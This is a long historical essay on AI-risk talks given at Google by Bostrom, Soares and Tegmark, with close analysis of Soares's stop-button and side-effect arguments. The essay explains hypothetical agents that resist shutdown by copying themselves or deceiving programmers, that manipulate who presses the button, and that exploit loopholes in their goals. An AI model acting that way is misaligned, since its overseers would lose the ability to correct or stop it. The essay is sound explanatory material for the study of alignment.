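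The book is vague about what anyone should do. Brundage, who thought very highly of it, complained that it offered few concrete suggestions. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but says little about which are which. He also proposes that AI researchers adopt a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, but a Google engineer could agree with that without changing their work.

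### Comparing the recordings

A listener who went through several of the recordings in November 2014 wrote that Bostrom gave roughly the same very condensed summary of the book each time, and that people who had read it would probably hear nothing new. This is the best evidence that he didn't tailor his talk for Google. But the listener was mainly interested in the questions and wasn't checking for small differences. The Google talk could have left out a sentence about extinction or ended with a different request.

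The timings are consistent with that. Questions started about 45 minutes into the Google video, 52 minutes into the Oxford one and 54 minutes into the Berkeley one, a difference long enough to account for a missing step of the argument. Introductions probably explain some of the difference, since Russell introduced the Berkeley talk, and a one-hour lunchtime slot at Google could explain the rest.

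Bostrom had begun his 2009 essay with the same claim, that people dominate because of their brains and not their muscles or teeth, so he did not design the opening for Google. The village idiot appears in the book and, according to Amara's transcript, in the TED talk, where Bostrom puts the physicist Ed Witten beside Einstein at the clever end of the scale. These look like stock examples that he used with every audience. The TED talk also mentions a system that can learn any game on the Atari console, which sounds a lot like DeepMind's. If Bostrom used that example at Google, he was describing the company's own technology to its staff, but he also used it for a general audience.

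Organisers advertised the talks in nearly the same words everywhere. C2ST, which hosted the Chicago talk, used the passage about gorillas and the first move that also appears in Google's description. Future of Life Institute's *Nick Bostrom* (2014), on the Harvard event, includes the question of whether artificial agents would save or destroy us, as does Google's description. The Oxford Martin School's version was slightly milder, warning that a superintelligence "could become very powerful", while Google's text had "extremely powerful" and added that it might be beyond our control. Nobody toned down the publicity for Google, but the publisher may well have supplied all of these descriptions, so they reveal little about Bostrom's choices.

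Bostrom also had plenty of material he could have added to tailor the talks, some of which might have suited engineers. Undated slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that Tegmark helped found, list dozens of technical research topics, such as tripwires for detecting dangerous behaviour and designs that would let people correct a system. Some are obscure problems in mathematical logic. A speaker who wanted to recruit Google's programmers might have spent ten minutes on such topics. Bostrom spent little time on them if the November listener was right that the talks contained nothing beyond the book.

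The clearest sign that Bostrom adjusted his tone for technical people comes from a 2015 meeting at the Royal Society in London, which Khatchadourian attended with him. The hall was full of AI researchers, including a group from Google. Bostrom began by assuring them that he was no Luddite, and said it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full potential. According to Khatchadourian, he avoided talk of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, but pressed the audience on the danger of building AI without regard to its ethics.

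That is an omission, given that existential risk is the main subject of his career, but it's less clear that it was a concession. Bostrom had been a transhumanist since the 1990s, part of a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome ageing and death, and he had paid to have his body frozen when he dies, so he meant the part about tragedy. He also told Khatchadourian that he talked more about risks than benefits because describing the pitfalls was more useful. At the Royal Society, he seems to have picked the half of his views that researchers would find easiest to hear. He may have done the same at Google, but one meeting the following year can't establish that, especially as he had no book to summarise at the Royal Society.

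### Kurzweil's question

The questions at Google began at 45:14, and Kurzweil spoke first. Written accounts of the event more or less stop there, and there seems to be no published transcript of what Kurzweil asked, how Bostrom answered, or what others in the audience asked. The same is true of the questions at Oxford, which took up about the last 20 minutes.

The two men's statements elsewhere do show where they disagreed. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was two decades before the median date in Bostrom's poll, so he was one of the few people who could have told Bostrom that his timetable was too slow. They differed more seriously over merging with machines, which Kurzweil was counting on for safety. Bostrom's book treats links between brains and computers as one of several possible routes to superintelligence, and as less plausible than AI. If Bostrom is right, a merger would probably come too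 late to help.

Kurzweil was also an odd representative of Google's staff, because he had been thinking about the subject for decades and was famous for his opinions on it. An ordinary engineer speaking next might have asked something different, or felt that the interesting disagreement had already happened.

### Sceptical researchers

The exchanges at the Royal Society are much better documented. One attendee objected that people can't even control basic computer worms. He expected AI to be spread over many systems and to keep adapting, so that people would work with it or for it, and not necessarily contain it. Bostrom admitted to being a little frustrated. He said that some people think the problem is hopeless and others think it will solve itself, and that both views conveniently imply nobody needs to make any effort now. This is a good reply to fatalism, but it doesn't address the attendee's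 more specific point that there may be no single machine to control.

Afterwards Bostrom talked to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind most modern AI, who then worked for Google. Hinton didn't expect AI before 2070 and put himself in the hopeless camp, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He also told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton was only one employee, and a very unusual one, but he already accepted much of the argument and kept doing the research, which casts some doubt on the idea that a speaker could change what happened at Google by persuading its staff.

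Most of the sceptics in the profile argued instead that AI was too far away to worry about. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle and had once replied briefly to one of Bostrom's talks, said nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. He agreed that the field would have to face deep philosophical questions one day, but he had looked into them decades earlier and decided that the problem was too remote to think about productively. His forecast now looks wrong, because hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose AI systems by 2025, when the ten years ended.

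There were signs at the time that such forecasts weren't reliable. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least 20 years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for pictures, though Poggio replied that it didn't understand what it saw. Russell liked to tell researchers about Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Other predictions were too optimistic. The scientists who founded the field in the 1950s hoped for a significant advance on language and self-improvement in a single summer. These stories support Bostrom's more modest claim that experts' confidence about dates isn't a good enough reason to put the work off.

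Researchers at Microsoft disagreed about AI risk. Some years before the tour, Eric Horvitz had organised a meeting on the long-term consequences of AI, because he thought it useful to ask what could go wrong even if the scenarios were crazy or improbable. The participants were mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion and worried about raising false alarm. Jaron Lanier, also at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the debate was really about religion, with people dramatising their beliefs as an end-of-days story. His claim is about motives, so it would not refute the argument about goals even if it were true of everyone who makes that argument. It is unknown whether Horvitz or Lanier attended Bostrom's talk on 9 September.

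Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that most people form an opinion on thinking machines too quickly, squeeze new ideas into familiar clichés, and for some bizarre reason feel they have to bring up science fiction. The argument with AI researchers got nastier after that. By November 2016, Etzioni had apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. The apology is in his response to Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

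Relations with Google's AI researchers went better. In 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published a joint paper on how to let people interrupt a learning system without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. In a document describing the effects of the institute's work, the University of Oxford cited the paper and quoted Orseau as having no doubt that the two groups would work together again. Universities write such documents to claim as much influence as they can, and nothing in this one connects the paper to the talk in Mountain View. But the paper's subject came directly from Bostrom's argument, and it gave engineers a specific problem to work on, which the book had mostly failed to do.

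## Nate Soares explains alignment to Google engineers

Soon after Armstrong and Orseau published their paper on interrupting a learning system, Nate Soares went to Google to explain why that problem is so hard. Soares ran MIRI, the nonprofit that had organised Bostrom's Berkeley event. He wasn't promoting a book, so this wasn't an author talk in the usual sense, but he made much the same argument as Bostrom in a form suited to programmers. MIRI published the text, so readers can check his reasoning step by step.

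According to the encyclopedia article *Nate Soares*, Soares studied computer science and economics, worked at Microsoft and Google, and left Google in 2014 to become a researcher at MIRI. The article dates the talk only to 2017. In the text published by MIRI, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares wrote only that he had given the talk recently. The Future of Life Institute posted a copy, Soares's *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), on 18 April, so he probably spoke between January and mid-April.

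MIRI describes the text as a modified transcript, so Soares may not have used these exact words. In both copies, he illustrates how AI could suddenly speed up by supposing that Google buys a promising start-up and gives it huge numbers of processors. Only MIRI's copy adds a comparison with the progress of Google's DeepMind at the board game Go, and it is unclear from the text alone whether the staff heard that comparison in the talk.

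### The cauldron

Soares began by dismissing a worry he blamed on journalists, that a clever enough machine will develop a human hunger for power or decide its goals are foolish and rebel. He called this "just confused", because a program only executes its instructions. He showed Mickey Mouse in Disney's *Fantasia* instead of the Terminator. Mickey enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and then can't stop it.

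Soares imagined the broom running a program with two parts. The first is a utility function, which gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it's empty. The second looks through the available actions, predicts the average score each would bring, and picks one with a high predicted score. He called this part "sorta-argmax". In mathematics, argmax is the input that gives a function its highest value, and he added "sorta" because checking every action would take too long for any machine.

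If *p* is the probability that the cauldron is full, the expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the broom acts to make *p* as high as it can. Soares supposed that the broom is already 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full. It could still be wrong, because there might be a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If one more bucket would raise its confidence to 99.99 percent, expected utility would rise from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. The program doesn't penalize effort or spilled water, so even this small gain makes pouring better than stopping. The broom would pour the next bucket too, even if it added only 0.00009.

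Mickey's own list of preferences is much longer. Soares gave it as −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if it's funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, "and a whole lot more". On that scale, a bucket that adds 0.0009 isn't worth pouring if it has more than about a 1 in 11,000 chance of causing a flood (0.0009 ÷ 10), or more than about a 1 in a billion chance of killing someone. Soares quoted Russell's general point that a system whose goal depends on only some of the things it can affect will often push the rest to extreme values. The broom's score depends on the water in the cauldron but not the water on the floor, so any amount can end up there.

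The example also shows that a goal can look modest and have no stopping point. If the broom earned a point for every bucket, the problem would be obvious, but it keeps pouring even though it can never score more than 1. A programmer might tell it to stop at 99 percent. That rule would prevent the extra buckets, but it would still allow an absurd plan that reached 99 percent. Soares listed getting a machine not to try too hard as an open research problem.

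### Penalties for side effects

The obvious fix is to penalize the robot for everything it changes apart from the cauldron. Soares mentioned this only in a footnote, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at MIRI, had worked through it in the talk that inspired Soares's, given at Stanford University on 5 May 2016. Yudkowsky's *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016) gives the date and setting, and MIRI's *AI Alignment* has an abridged transcript.

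In Yudkowsky's version, the robot scores 1 minus its impact if the cauldron is full and 0 minus its impact if it's empty, so its behaviour depends on how the programmers measure impact. They might count the things an action disturbs. This works while the robot has a simple picture of the world, but once it learns about gravity, it will conclude that every movement disturbs everything. Yudkowsky pointed out that his hand's gravity was accelerating the moon by about 10^−30 metres per second squared. Every action then carries the same penalty, so the penalty can't affect which one the robot picks.

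The programmers might instead measure how far an action moves each variable from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing, and add up the distances. The pull on the moon then hardly counts. Yudkowsky also objected to this version. He argued that a robot that cured someone's cancer would have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway, because that would keep the death statistics the same. Since weather may be chaotic, almost anything the robot does could put the air's molecules in different places a year later, so the measure would give it little reason not to rearrange them to suit its goals. The robot would also have a reason to trick people into thinking it had done nothing.

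These are faults in particular formulas, and they don't prove that every formula is faulty. A crude penalty might be good enough for a robot that can only carry buckets. But the first penalty fails when the robot gets smarter, which is when a failure could do more harm.

### The stop button

Soares agreed with the common objection that engineers could build a machine that lets people pull the plug, but said they would have to design it that way on purpose. A broom can't fill the cauldron once it's switched off, so its program favours actions that keep it running, such as copying itself to the internet or tricking the programmers into thinking it's safe. He added that nobody should run code that would resist shutdown, even if they're sure the attempt would fail.

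The simplest design gives the machine a score of 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off and 1 for being suspended once it's on. If the definition of "suspended" has a loophole, the machine could stop while a helper program it had built kept pouring. Even without a loophole, the machine has a reason to bring about whichever outcome is easier. If its expected score is 0.999 from filling the cauldron and 0.9999 from being suspended, it gains 0.0009 by getting somebody to press the button. If being suspended is riskier than filling the cauldron, it gains by keeping people away from the button.

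Soares wanted a design that meets three conditions. The operator can switch the machine from its normal goal to the goal of being suspended. The machine has no incentive to influence which goal is active. And if its ordinary work might break the switch, it has an incentive to prevent that. A second design tries to achieve this by adding a compensating term, θ, to the score the machine gets when the button is on:

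θ = (best expected score for filling the cauldron) − (best expected score for being suspended)

If the best plan for filling is worth 0.9 and the best plan for suspending is worth 1, θ is −0.1, and the machine's expected value is 0.9 either way. It no longer has an incentive to cause or prevent a button press, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose a software update would damage its ability to suspend itself, so that its best plan for suspending is worth only 0.2. θ rises to 0.7, the expected value stays at 0.9, and the machine loses nothing by accepting the update. Soares said the machine behaves as if the probability of a button press were zero, and will approve an update that deletes the button's code.

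At Stanford, Yudkowsky also described a third design, which looks for a plan that is best given how likely that same plan makes a button press. Often no such plan exists. Soares left this out and told Google that research hadn't got much further. He cited Armstrong and Orseau's paper and one that he, Yudkowsky and Armstrong had written with another colleague. He didn't cite Russell's off-switch game, in which a machine's uncertainty about its own goal can give it a reason to let people stop it. A few failed attempts by a small group make it harder to say that somebody can just add an off switch, though they don't show that the problem is insoluble.

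### Rockets and space probes

Soares summed up the case for worrying in four propositions. The first two were the orthogonality thesis, which he thought most programmers grasp intuitively, and instrumental convergence. The third was that general-purpose AI will probably improve a lot and quickly, and the fourth was that alignment is difficult.

He supported the fourth mostly with comparisons from engineering. Rockets explode far more often than aeroplanes crash, because rockets are under greater stress and small faults do more damage. Computer security is hard because an attacker can search for a dozen bugs that seem harmless and chain them together. Software for a space probe is harder to get right than a phone app, because engineers can correct it only while the probe's antenna, receiver and patching code all work.

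Soares said that NASA sometimes has three teams write the same program separately and uses the majority result. If each version fails independently in one case out of a thousand, two or more fail together in only about three cases in a million. This protects against programming errors, but not against a mistake in the specification, which all three teams would follow. The broom's utility function is a mistake in the specification, so three flawless versions of its program would all keep the broom pouring.

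The probe comparison also holds only if people get just one real attempt. If AI improves slowly, they might learn enough from small failures to avoid a large one, so Soares's fourth proposition depends heavily on the third.

### What Soares changed for Google

Soares took a lot of this from Yudkowsky's Stanford talk, although much of it looks as if he designed it for engineers. The outline of Yudkowsky's talk already includes lessons from NASA and cryptography, and the slides, *AI Alignment* (2016), open with the same quotation from Russell. The *Fantasia* pictures in Soares's text have file names dated 4 May 2016, the day before Yudkowsky spoke.

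Soares did make the example more like a program. Yudkowsky gave only the utility function, but Soares also described the search that uses it. He raised the penalty for a death from Yudkowsky's thousand points to a million. He cut the worked examples of side-effect penalties and a passage on whether a machine that can rewrite itself would keep its goals. He also cut a remark Yudkowsky credited to Norvig, that Asimov's first law of robotics makes the others irrelevant because there's always some tiny chance of a person coming to harm. Norvig worked at Google, so a speaker trying to please the company would probably have kept it.

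These changes don't soften the argument. Soares never mentioned extinction in the text, but he told the staff that the future of civilisation may depend on people writing code that works on the first deploy. He said that until the right people could use AI safely, the field shouldn't concentrate on keeping it away from the wrong people. In his words, "Good intentions aren't sneezed into computer programs by kind-hearted programmers." This avoids casting Google as the villain, but it also means the company's good intentions wouldn't help.

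Soares encouraged anyone interested to try the problems, and recommended a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford. Yudkowsky had likewise invited his Stanford listeners to get in touch if they were good at spotting flaws. Neither asked anyone to stop building AI in these passages, though Soares would call for that in his 2025 book. In its May 2017 newsletter, MIRI recommended the Google talk as probably the best general introduction to its alignment work (MIRI, 2017), which suggests that the talk also suited people outside Google. A year later, Nautilus used the talk's *Fantasia* image in a profile of the "Ex-Googler" titled *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"* (2018).

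The published text doesn't include any questions from the staff, and no record of them has turned up. Soares also posted the text on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*. One reader there suspected another flaw in θ. If the machine could influence the estimate of its chance of filling the cauldron, it could get a higher score after a button press by making that estimate too high, since a higher estimate makes θ bigger. Another reader asked why Soares had set consciousness aside, when a future full of conscious machines might be good. Someone replying for MIRI said that a machine that shared people's values should look after conscious machines too, whereas a conscious machine wouldn't necessarily do anything good.

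### Systems that nobody gave a utility function

A machine learning engineer could object that real systems aren't built like the broom. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting huge numbers of internal values until its outputs score better, but the finished network needn't contain that score or plan to raise it. If it does neither, the calculation about 0.0009 may not describe anything a real system does.

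Yudkowsky addressed this at Stanford. He argued that an agent advanced enough to avoid obviously self-defeating choices will behave as if it had a utility function, however it works inside. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × U($1m) > 0.45 × U($5m), which contradicts the second preference. The second choice is the same as the first, except that it is offered only if a coin lands heads. Yudkowsky could therefore charge someone with both preferences a penny to switch to the $5 million option before the flip and, if the coin came up heads, another penny to switch back.

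This is a good argument for consistency, but it doesn't show that a consistent machine would behave like the broom. Any behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that scores 1 for exactly that behaviour and 0 for everything else, so a machine could be perfectly consistent and still let people switch it off.

Soares left the argument out at Google, although engineers there were more likely than most people to raise the objection. He also didn't build the talk around machine learning, as MIRI had for a general audience in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk that considered future systems resembling present ones. He instead answered the objection with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured brains only for spreading genes, yet people want love, fun and good food for their own sake, and they use birth control. Training a network might likewise produce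 a system whose goals match the score during training and diverge from it later. In that case the lack of an explicit utility function makes things worse, because Mickey could at least read the broom's utility function. Soares thought the most important task was finding a way to look inside such a system and check its goals.

A footnote gives another real case, like Eurisko's fleets, of a search finding something nobody expected. The researchers Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up the signal from nearby test equipment and played it back. So a search can exploit a loophole without an explicit plan. But the stop-button argument depends on a system that keeps working towards an outcome over time, and neither the circuit nor the comparison with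 evolution shows that training will produce one.

By 2025 the leading systems were language models, and the broom example looked dated in one respect. A current model asked how to fill a cauldron will normally understand that nobody wants a flood. Soares had anticipated this in another footnote, where he argued that a machine can know what people mean without having that as its goal. His argument is sound, but developers have trained models to follow people's intended meaning in most everyday requests, which is more than the example would lead anyone to expect. His worry about how models will behave in situations unlike their training remains.

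Soares himself later put more weight on training. Jim Rutt's *EP 327*, a podcast interview with Soares about his 2025 book, lists among its topics the idea that language models are "grown" and "wanting as an effective strategy". The second phrase suggests a better reply to the objection than the argument from consistency. If persistently pursuing an outcome helps a system succeed at hard tasks, training on hard tasks may produce that persistence without anyone programming it in. Only experiments on trained systems can show how often this happens.

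*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) argues that tales of AI with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Its first example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which GPT-4 couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots and went to a website where it could hire a human. Soares had also rejected the idea of a natural will to survive. By his reasoning, a machine might hire somebody simply because the task required it, so the essay doesn't refute the instrumental argument. But language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fight for their lives, and a model might imitate those machines. Soares was therefore probably too quick in 2017 to call the expectation of human-like desires confused. If imitation is the cause, developers may need to change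 what the model learns from, and a better formula for the stop button wouldn't help much.

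## Tegmark presents Life 3.0 at Google, 2017

Max Tegmark visited Google a few months after Soares and presented a more cheerful version of the case. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and his book *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* had just come out. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2017) noted in *On Tegmark's Life 3.0* that the book largely covers the same ground as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark agreed with Bostrom that people should work out how to control superintelligent machines before building them, but he put much more weight on the good that could follow if they did.

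### The tour

*Life 3.0* came out on 29 August 2017. Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center*, a page for journalists, lists an author tour of Boston, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco and Seattle, but no companies. The evidence that Tegmark spoke at companies comes from his own institute. In *FLI September, 2017 Newsletter*, Kumar (2017) reported on 15 October that Tegmark had given talks on the west coast, "including at Microsoft and Google headquarters", and would go on to the Boston area, Toronto, London and Stockholm. He therefore probably spoke at Google in Mountain View in September. No written account seems to give the exact day or the host's name.

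Google's recording lasts 1 hour, 2 minutes and 16 seconds, according to the video listing *max tegmark lecture on life 3.0*. It might show a different visit, because Tegmark works near Google's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had presented his previous book there, according to the description copied in Rocket Reviews' *Max Tegmark*. BCG GAMMA, the data science arm of the Boston Consulting Group, co-hosted a lecture on the book in November 2018, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark lecture on Life 3.0* (2022).

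As in Bostrom's case, the Microsoft visit was paired with a public talk for Town Hall Seattle, and no recording or report of what Tegmark told Microsoft has turned up. Two other public talks could be compared with the one at Google. The first was at the Commonwealth Club, a public forum in San Francisco. An events calendar, Bay Area Science's *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists it for Tuesday 5 September. The event sold out, and the club streamed it live. The second was in Cambridge, England, on Sunday 29 October, in a series run by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The recording of the Cambridge talk runs 75 minutes.

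There seems to be no published transcript of the Google talk or of either public one, so readers can't use written records to compare the jokes or the order of the material. Transcripts are available for a long interview Tegmark gave on the day the book came out and for his 2018 TED talk. They are the best guide to what he was saying that autumn, though they can't show what he left out at Google.

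### Stages of life and a rising sea

Tegmark sorts life by how much of itself it can redesign. Life 1.0 covers most living things, such as bacteria, whose bodies and behaviour both come from evolution. A bacterium can't learn a new skill, so its species adapts only over generations. People are Life 2.0. Their bodies still come mostly from evolution, but they write much of their own software by learning languages, trades and customs. Life 3.0 would also design its own hardware. Tegmark joked in his TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, that pacemakers and cochlear implants have already made people "Life 2.1".

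Tegmark's version numbers give programmers an easy way into the subject, but they also make Life 3.0 sound like an upgrade. That's an odd choice, since he thinks it will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals" (quoted in Derek Sivers's notes on *Life 3.0*). The definition doesn't specify which goals, so it almost implies the orthogonality thesis. It also leaves out consciousness. In the interview (Davey, *Transcript*, 2017), Tegmark said that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile cares where it's going, not whether it feels anything. In an excerpt from the book, he similarly locates the danger of superintelligence in its competence rather than malice.

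The flooding picture comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. It shows human tasks as places in a landscape, where height represents how hard a task is for a machine and the sea covers whatever machines can already do. Arithmetic went under long ago, followed by chess and then Go. Tegmark advises anyone choosing a career to stay away from the waterfront. The most important peak is AI design, because once the water covers it, machines can raise the water level themselves, which is the intelligence explosion Good described.

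The picture of a rising sea describes past progress well but is of little use for prediction. Height stands for how hard a task is for machines, so any task they master is counted as low ground afterward, even if people had thought it was high. The picture also doesn't show how fast the sea is rising, or whether the last peaks are two or a thousand times as high as the foothills. The engineers in the audience may have known more about that than Tegmark did.

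Tegmark uses a rocket metaphor to connect the parts of his argument. He credits it to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and in Amara's transcript of the TED talk it comes before the definition of intelligence. A rocket needs a powerful engine, but the crew also has to steer it and decide where to go. For AI, the power is what companies like Google were building, the steering is safety research, and the destination is the kind of society people want. Tegmark had already used the metaphor in the August interview, before the TED talk, so he very likely used it at Google.

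Tegmark also drew examples from Google's own work, but these were part of his standard talk, and he used them with other audiences too. At TED he cited AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. On Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, an educational podcast, he described a simulated figure that taught itself to walk, another Google project. Sometimes the host made the local connection, as when GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, wondered whether the first superhuman intelligence would emerge from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.

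### Safety as ordinary engineering

Tegmark objected to people who called Elon Musk a doomsayer. He told GeekWire that thinking through what might go wrong "isn't scaremongering – it's basic engineering", and that this was how people got to the moon. With older technology, people could learn from mistakes: they invented fire and later the fire extinguisher, then cars and later seat belts. He thinks learning from mistakes is a terrible strategy for nuclear weapons or superhuman AI, because people might not get another chance after the first serious one.

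This is a shrewd way to talk to engineers because it makes safety part of doing the job well. They don't have to believe in hostile robots or feel accused of anything. Tegmark used space missions to show that careful people succeed, while Soares had used them in his own talk at Google to show how hard the problem is.

The moon landings fit his argument less well than he suggested. In 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts and NASA redesigned the capsule, so the programme did learn from a fatal mistake. Its engineers also knew what they wanted the rocket to do and understood the physics. Tegmark acknowledged that nobody could yet say the same of AI. A machine would have to learn people's goals, adopt them and keep them as it got smarter. He compared the last step to children growing bored with Lego they once loved, and didn't want machines to get bored with people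 in the same way. Describing this work as engineering doesn't show that anyone can complete it.

Tegmark's main argument on timing was that safety research should start early, because answers needed in 30 years might take 30 years to find. He described a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, which could be won by slowing the technology down or speeding up safety research. He called slowing down "both unrealistic and perhaps undesirable", which left speeding up the research. If superintelligence is 30 years away and the safety problem would take 60 years at the current pace, research has to go twice as fast. More money could achieve that if the work divides into many separate problems, but not if each result depends on the one before. Tegmark gave no estimate of how long the work would take. He said that almost all the funding went into making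 AI more powerful, and if so, a little extra money for safety was probably a bargain, though it might not have been enough.

His insurance argument has a similar gap. To people who put the chance of human-level AI at 1 percent, which he thought was much too low, he pointed out that they insure their houses against fires that are even less likely. But an insurer reliably pays after a fire, while safety research only helps if it works. If the chance is 1 percent, and research would cut the risk of disaster from human-level AI from 50 percent to 40, the research prevents a disaster in one case out of a thousand. That could easily be worth funding when everyone's life is at stake. But the research is worth nothing if it can't change the outcome, and the comparison with house insurance doesn't help anyone judge whether it can.

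Tegmark also claimed that work on today's systems is a step toward solving the harder problem. He asked how anyone could trust a superintelligent machine if they can't build a laptop that doesn't crash. He told GeekWire he hoped for software that is provably free of bugs, and that passengers would refuse to ride in a self-driving car without it. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification. It would be very useful against hackers, but it wouldn't catch the mistake in Soares's broom example, which was in the specification.

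His examples of "baby ethics", meaning simple values that nearly everyone shares, come closer to the problem of goals. The airliners used in the September 11 attacks had computers on board but no rule against flying into buildings. In 2015 a suicidal Germanwings pilot used the autopilot to fly into the Alps, although the map database included the mountains. Tegmark thought a few lines of code could have prevented that. But a rule in the autopilot wouldn't stop someone flying by hand, and a rule that can overrule the pilot is dangerous if the machine can't detect when its information is wrong. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings, the crews couldn't recover, and 346 people died.

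### Jobs and weapons

The blurbs for the two public talks differed in how much they emphasized jobs and weapons. The Commonwealth Club's *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* advertised a talk about how AI was changing work, laws, weapons and hacking, and mentioned superintelligence only indirectly, as technology that designs its own hardware. The Cambridge abstract described jobs and weapons as topics people already discussed, and called the prospect of machines outsmarting people at everything "the elephant in the room" (University of Cambridge's *Life 3.0* (2017)). Tegmark had used almost the same sentence in the August interview, so he probably wrote the Cambridge abstract, and the difference in emphasis may only reflect who wrote each blurb.

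Discussing jobs on a podcast, Tegmark said that if machines produced everything and governments shared out some of the wealth, people would get a free vacation for life. If he owned all the AI and shared nothing, causing mass starvation, that would be "less fun". The joke works on a podcast because a physics professor obviously doesn't own all the AI. At Google, it would have been about the people in the room, or at least the company's shareholders. Whether and how he told it there would be a better test of whether he tailored his talk to the audience than anything he said about superintelligence.

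Autonomous weapons were an easier subject for Tegmark to raise in Mountain View than they might seem, because two of Google's most prominent AI people also supported a ban. That August, the founders and chief executives of about 100 companies had asked the United Nations to ban the weapons, and *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) named Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Google's DeepMind among them. DeepMind had also ruled out military use when Google bought it.

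### Different requests for different people

In the August interview, Tegmark said AI researchers should look up the technical problems and spend some time on them. He said people with money should give some to nonprofits that fund safety research, including his own, and politicians should make safety a standard part of computer science funding. Everyone else, he said, should learn enough to join the conversation, talk about the future at parties, and post their hopes on a website he had set up. He gave GeekWire's readers much the same advice, though he suggested talking in bars rather than at parties, and also asked them to consider whether they owned their phones or their phones owned them.

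The closest documented example of Tegmark addressing a technical audience came five days before publication, on an MIT panel about the ethics of AI. In CBMM's *Discussion Panel*, he told researchers who were working out how to build intelligence to think about what they wanted to do with that knowledge. He called himself "a pretty happy camper" and repeated the line about power and wisdom. He tailored his request to his listeners, but he did so openly, since anyone could hear the whole list on the podcast. If he told Google's engineers to work on safety and the Cambridge audience to go home and talk about it, he was following that list.

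Tegmark's talk included no advice for people at AI companies as employees, such as pressing their managers to spend more on safety or refusing work they thought reckless. The Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines from a conference his institute organised in 2017, would have supported such advice, since they say that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Tact may explain why he left this out at Google, but he left it out of the podcast too. His Google talk also contained no call to slow AI development, but he wasn't softening his message for that audience, since he told the general public that slowing down was unrealistic. His institute later changed its position, and by November 2025 its newsletter was promoting a petition to ban the development of superintelligence.

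### Questions about the book

There seems to be no written record of what Google's staff asked Tegmark or how he answered. The August interview is a partial substitute. Ariel Conn, who conducted it, worked for Tegmark's institute and wasn't trying to catch him out, but a sceptical engineer might have asked some of the same questions.

Conn asked what he would say to the many AI researchers who saw no need to worry about long-term risks. Tegmark replied that the book doesn't tell people whether to worry. Leading researchers disagree about when, if ever, superhuman AI will arrive and what would happen next, and he found it boring to quibble about worry when people could ask what would help. That answer lets a sceptic and a pessimist work on the same project, and it may explain why Kurzweil, by then at Google, and Bostrom both endorsed the book. It's also a little evasive, because later in the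 same interview Tegmark said that human-level AI could plausibly arrive within decades and that the decision about superintelligence would be the most important humanity ever makes.

He was vaguer still when Conn asked which of the book's 12 futures with superintelligence were most likely. They range from a libertarian utopia to an AI that destroys humanity. Tegmark answered that he'd like to take the challenges in order, and talked about lost jobs, cheap autonomous weapons and the autopilots. These are near-term harms, and they don't help rank the 12 futures. Asked whether he hoped for a conscious AI, he said he hoped first for answers to the big questions. But he said consciousness matters because, if machines outlive people and feel nothing, the universe might as well be dead, however much the machines achieve.

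Conn also asked what people would do if AI ended poverty and solved the world's great problems. Tegmark said that material comfort doesn't guarantee happiness, and mentioned medieval princes who had all the money they needed and ruined themselves with opium. He was still optimistic, because children seemed perfectly happy without jobs.

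## Russell's Human Compatible and the companies, 2019 to 2020

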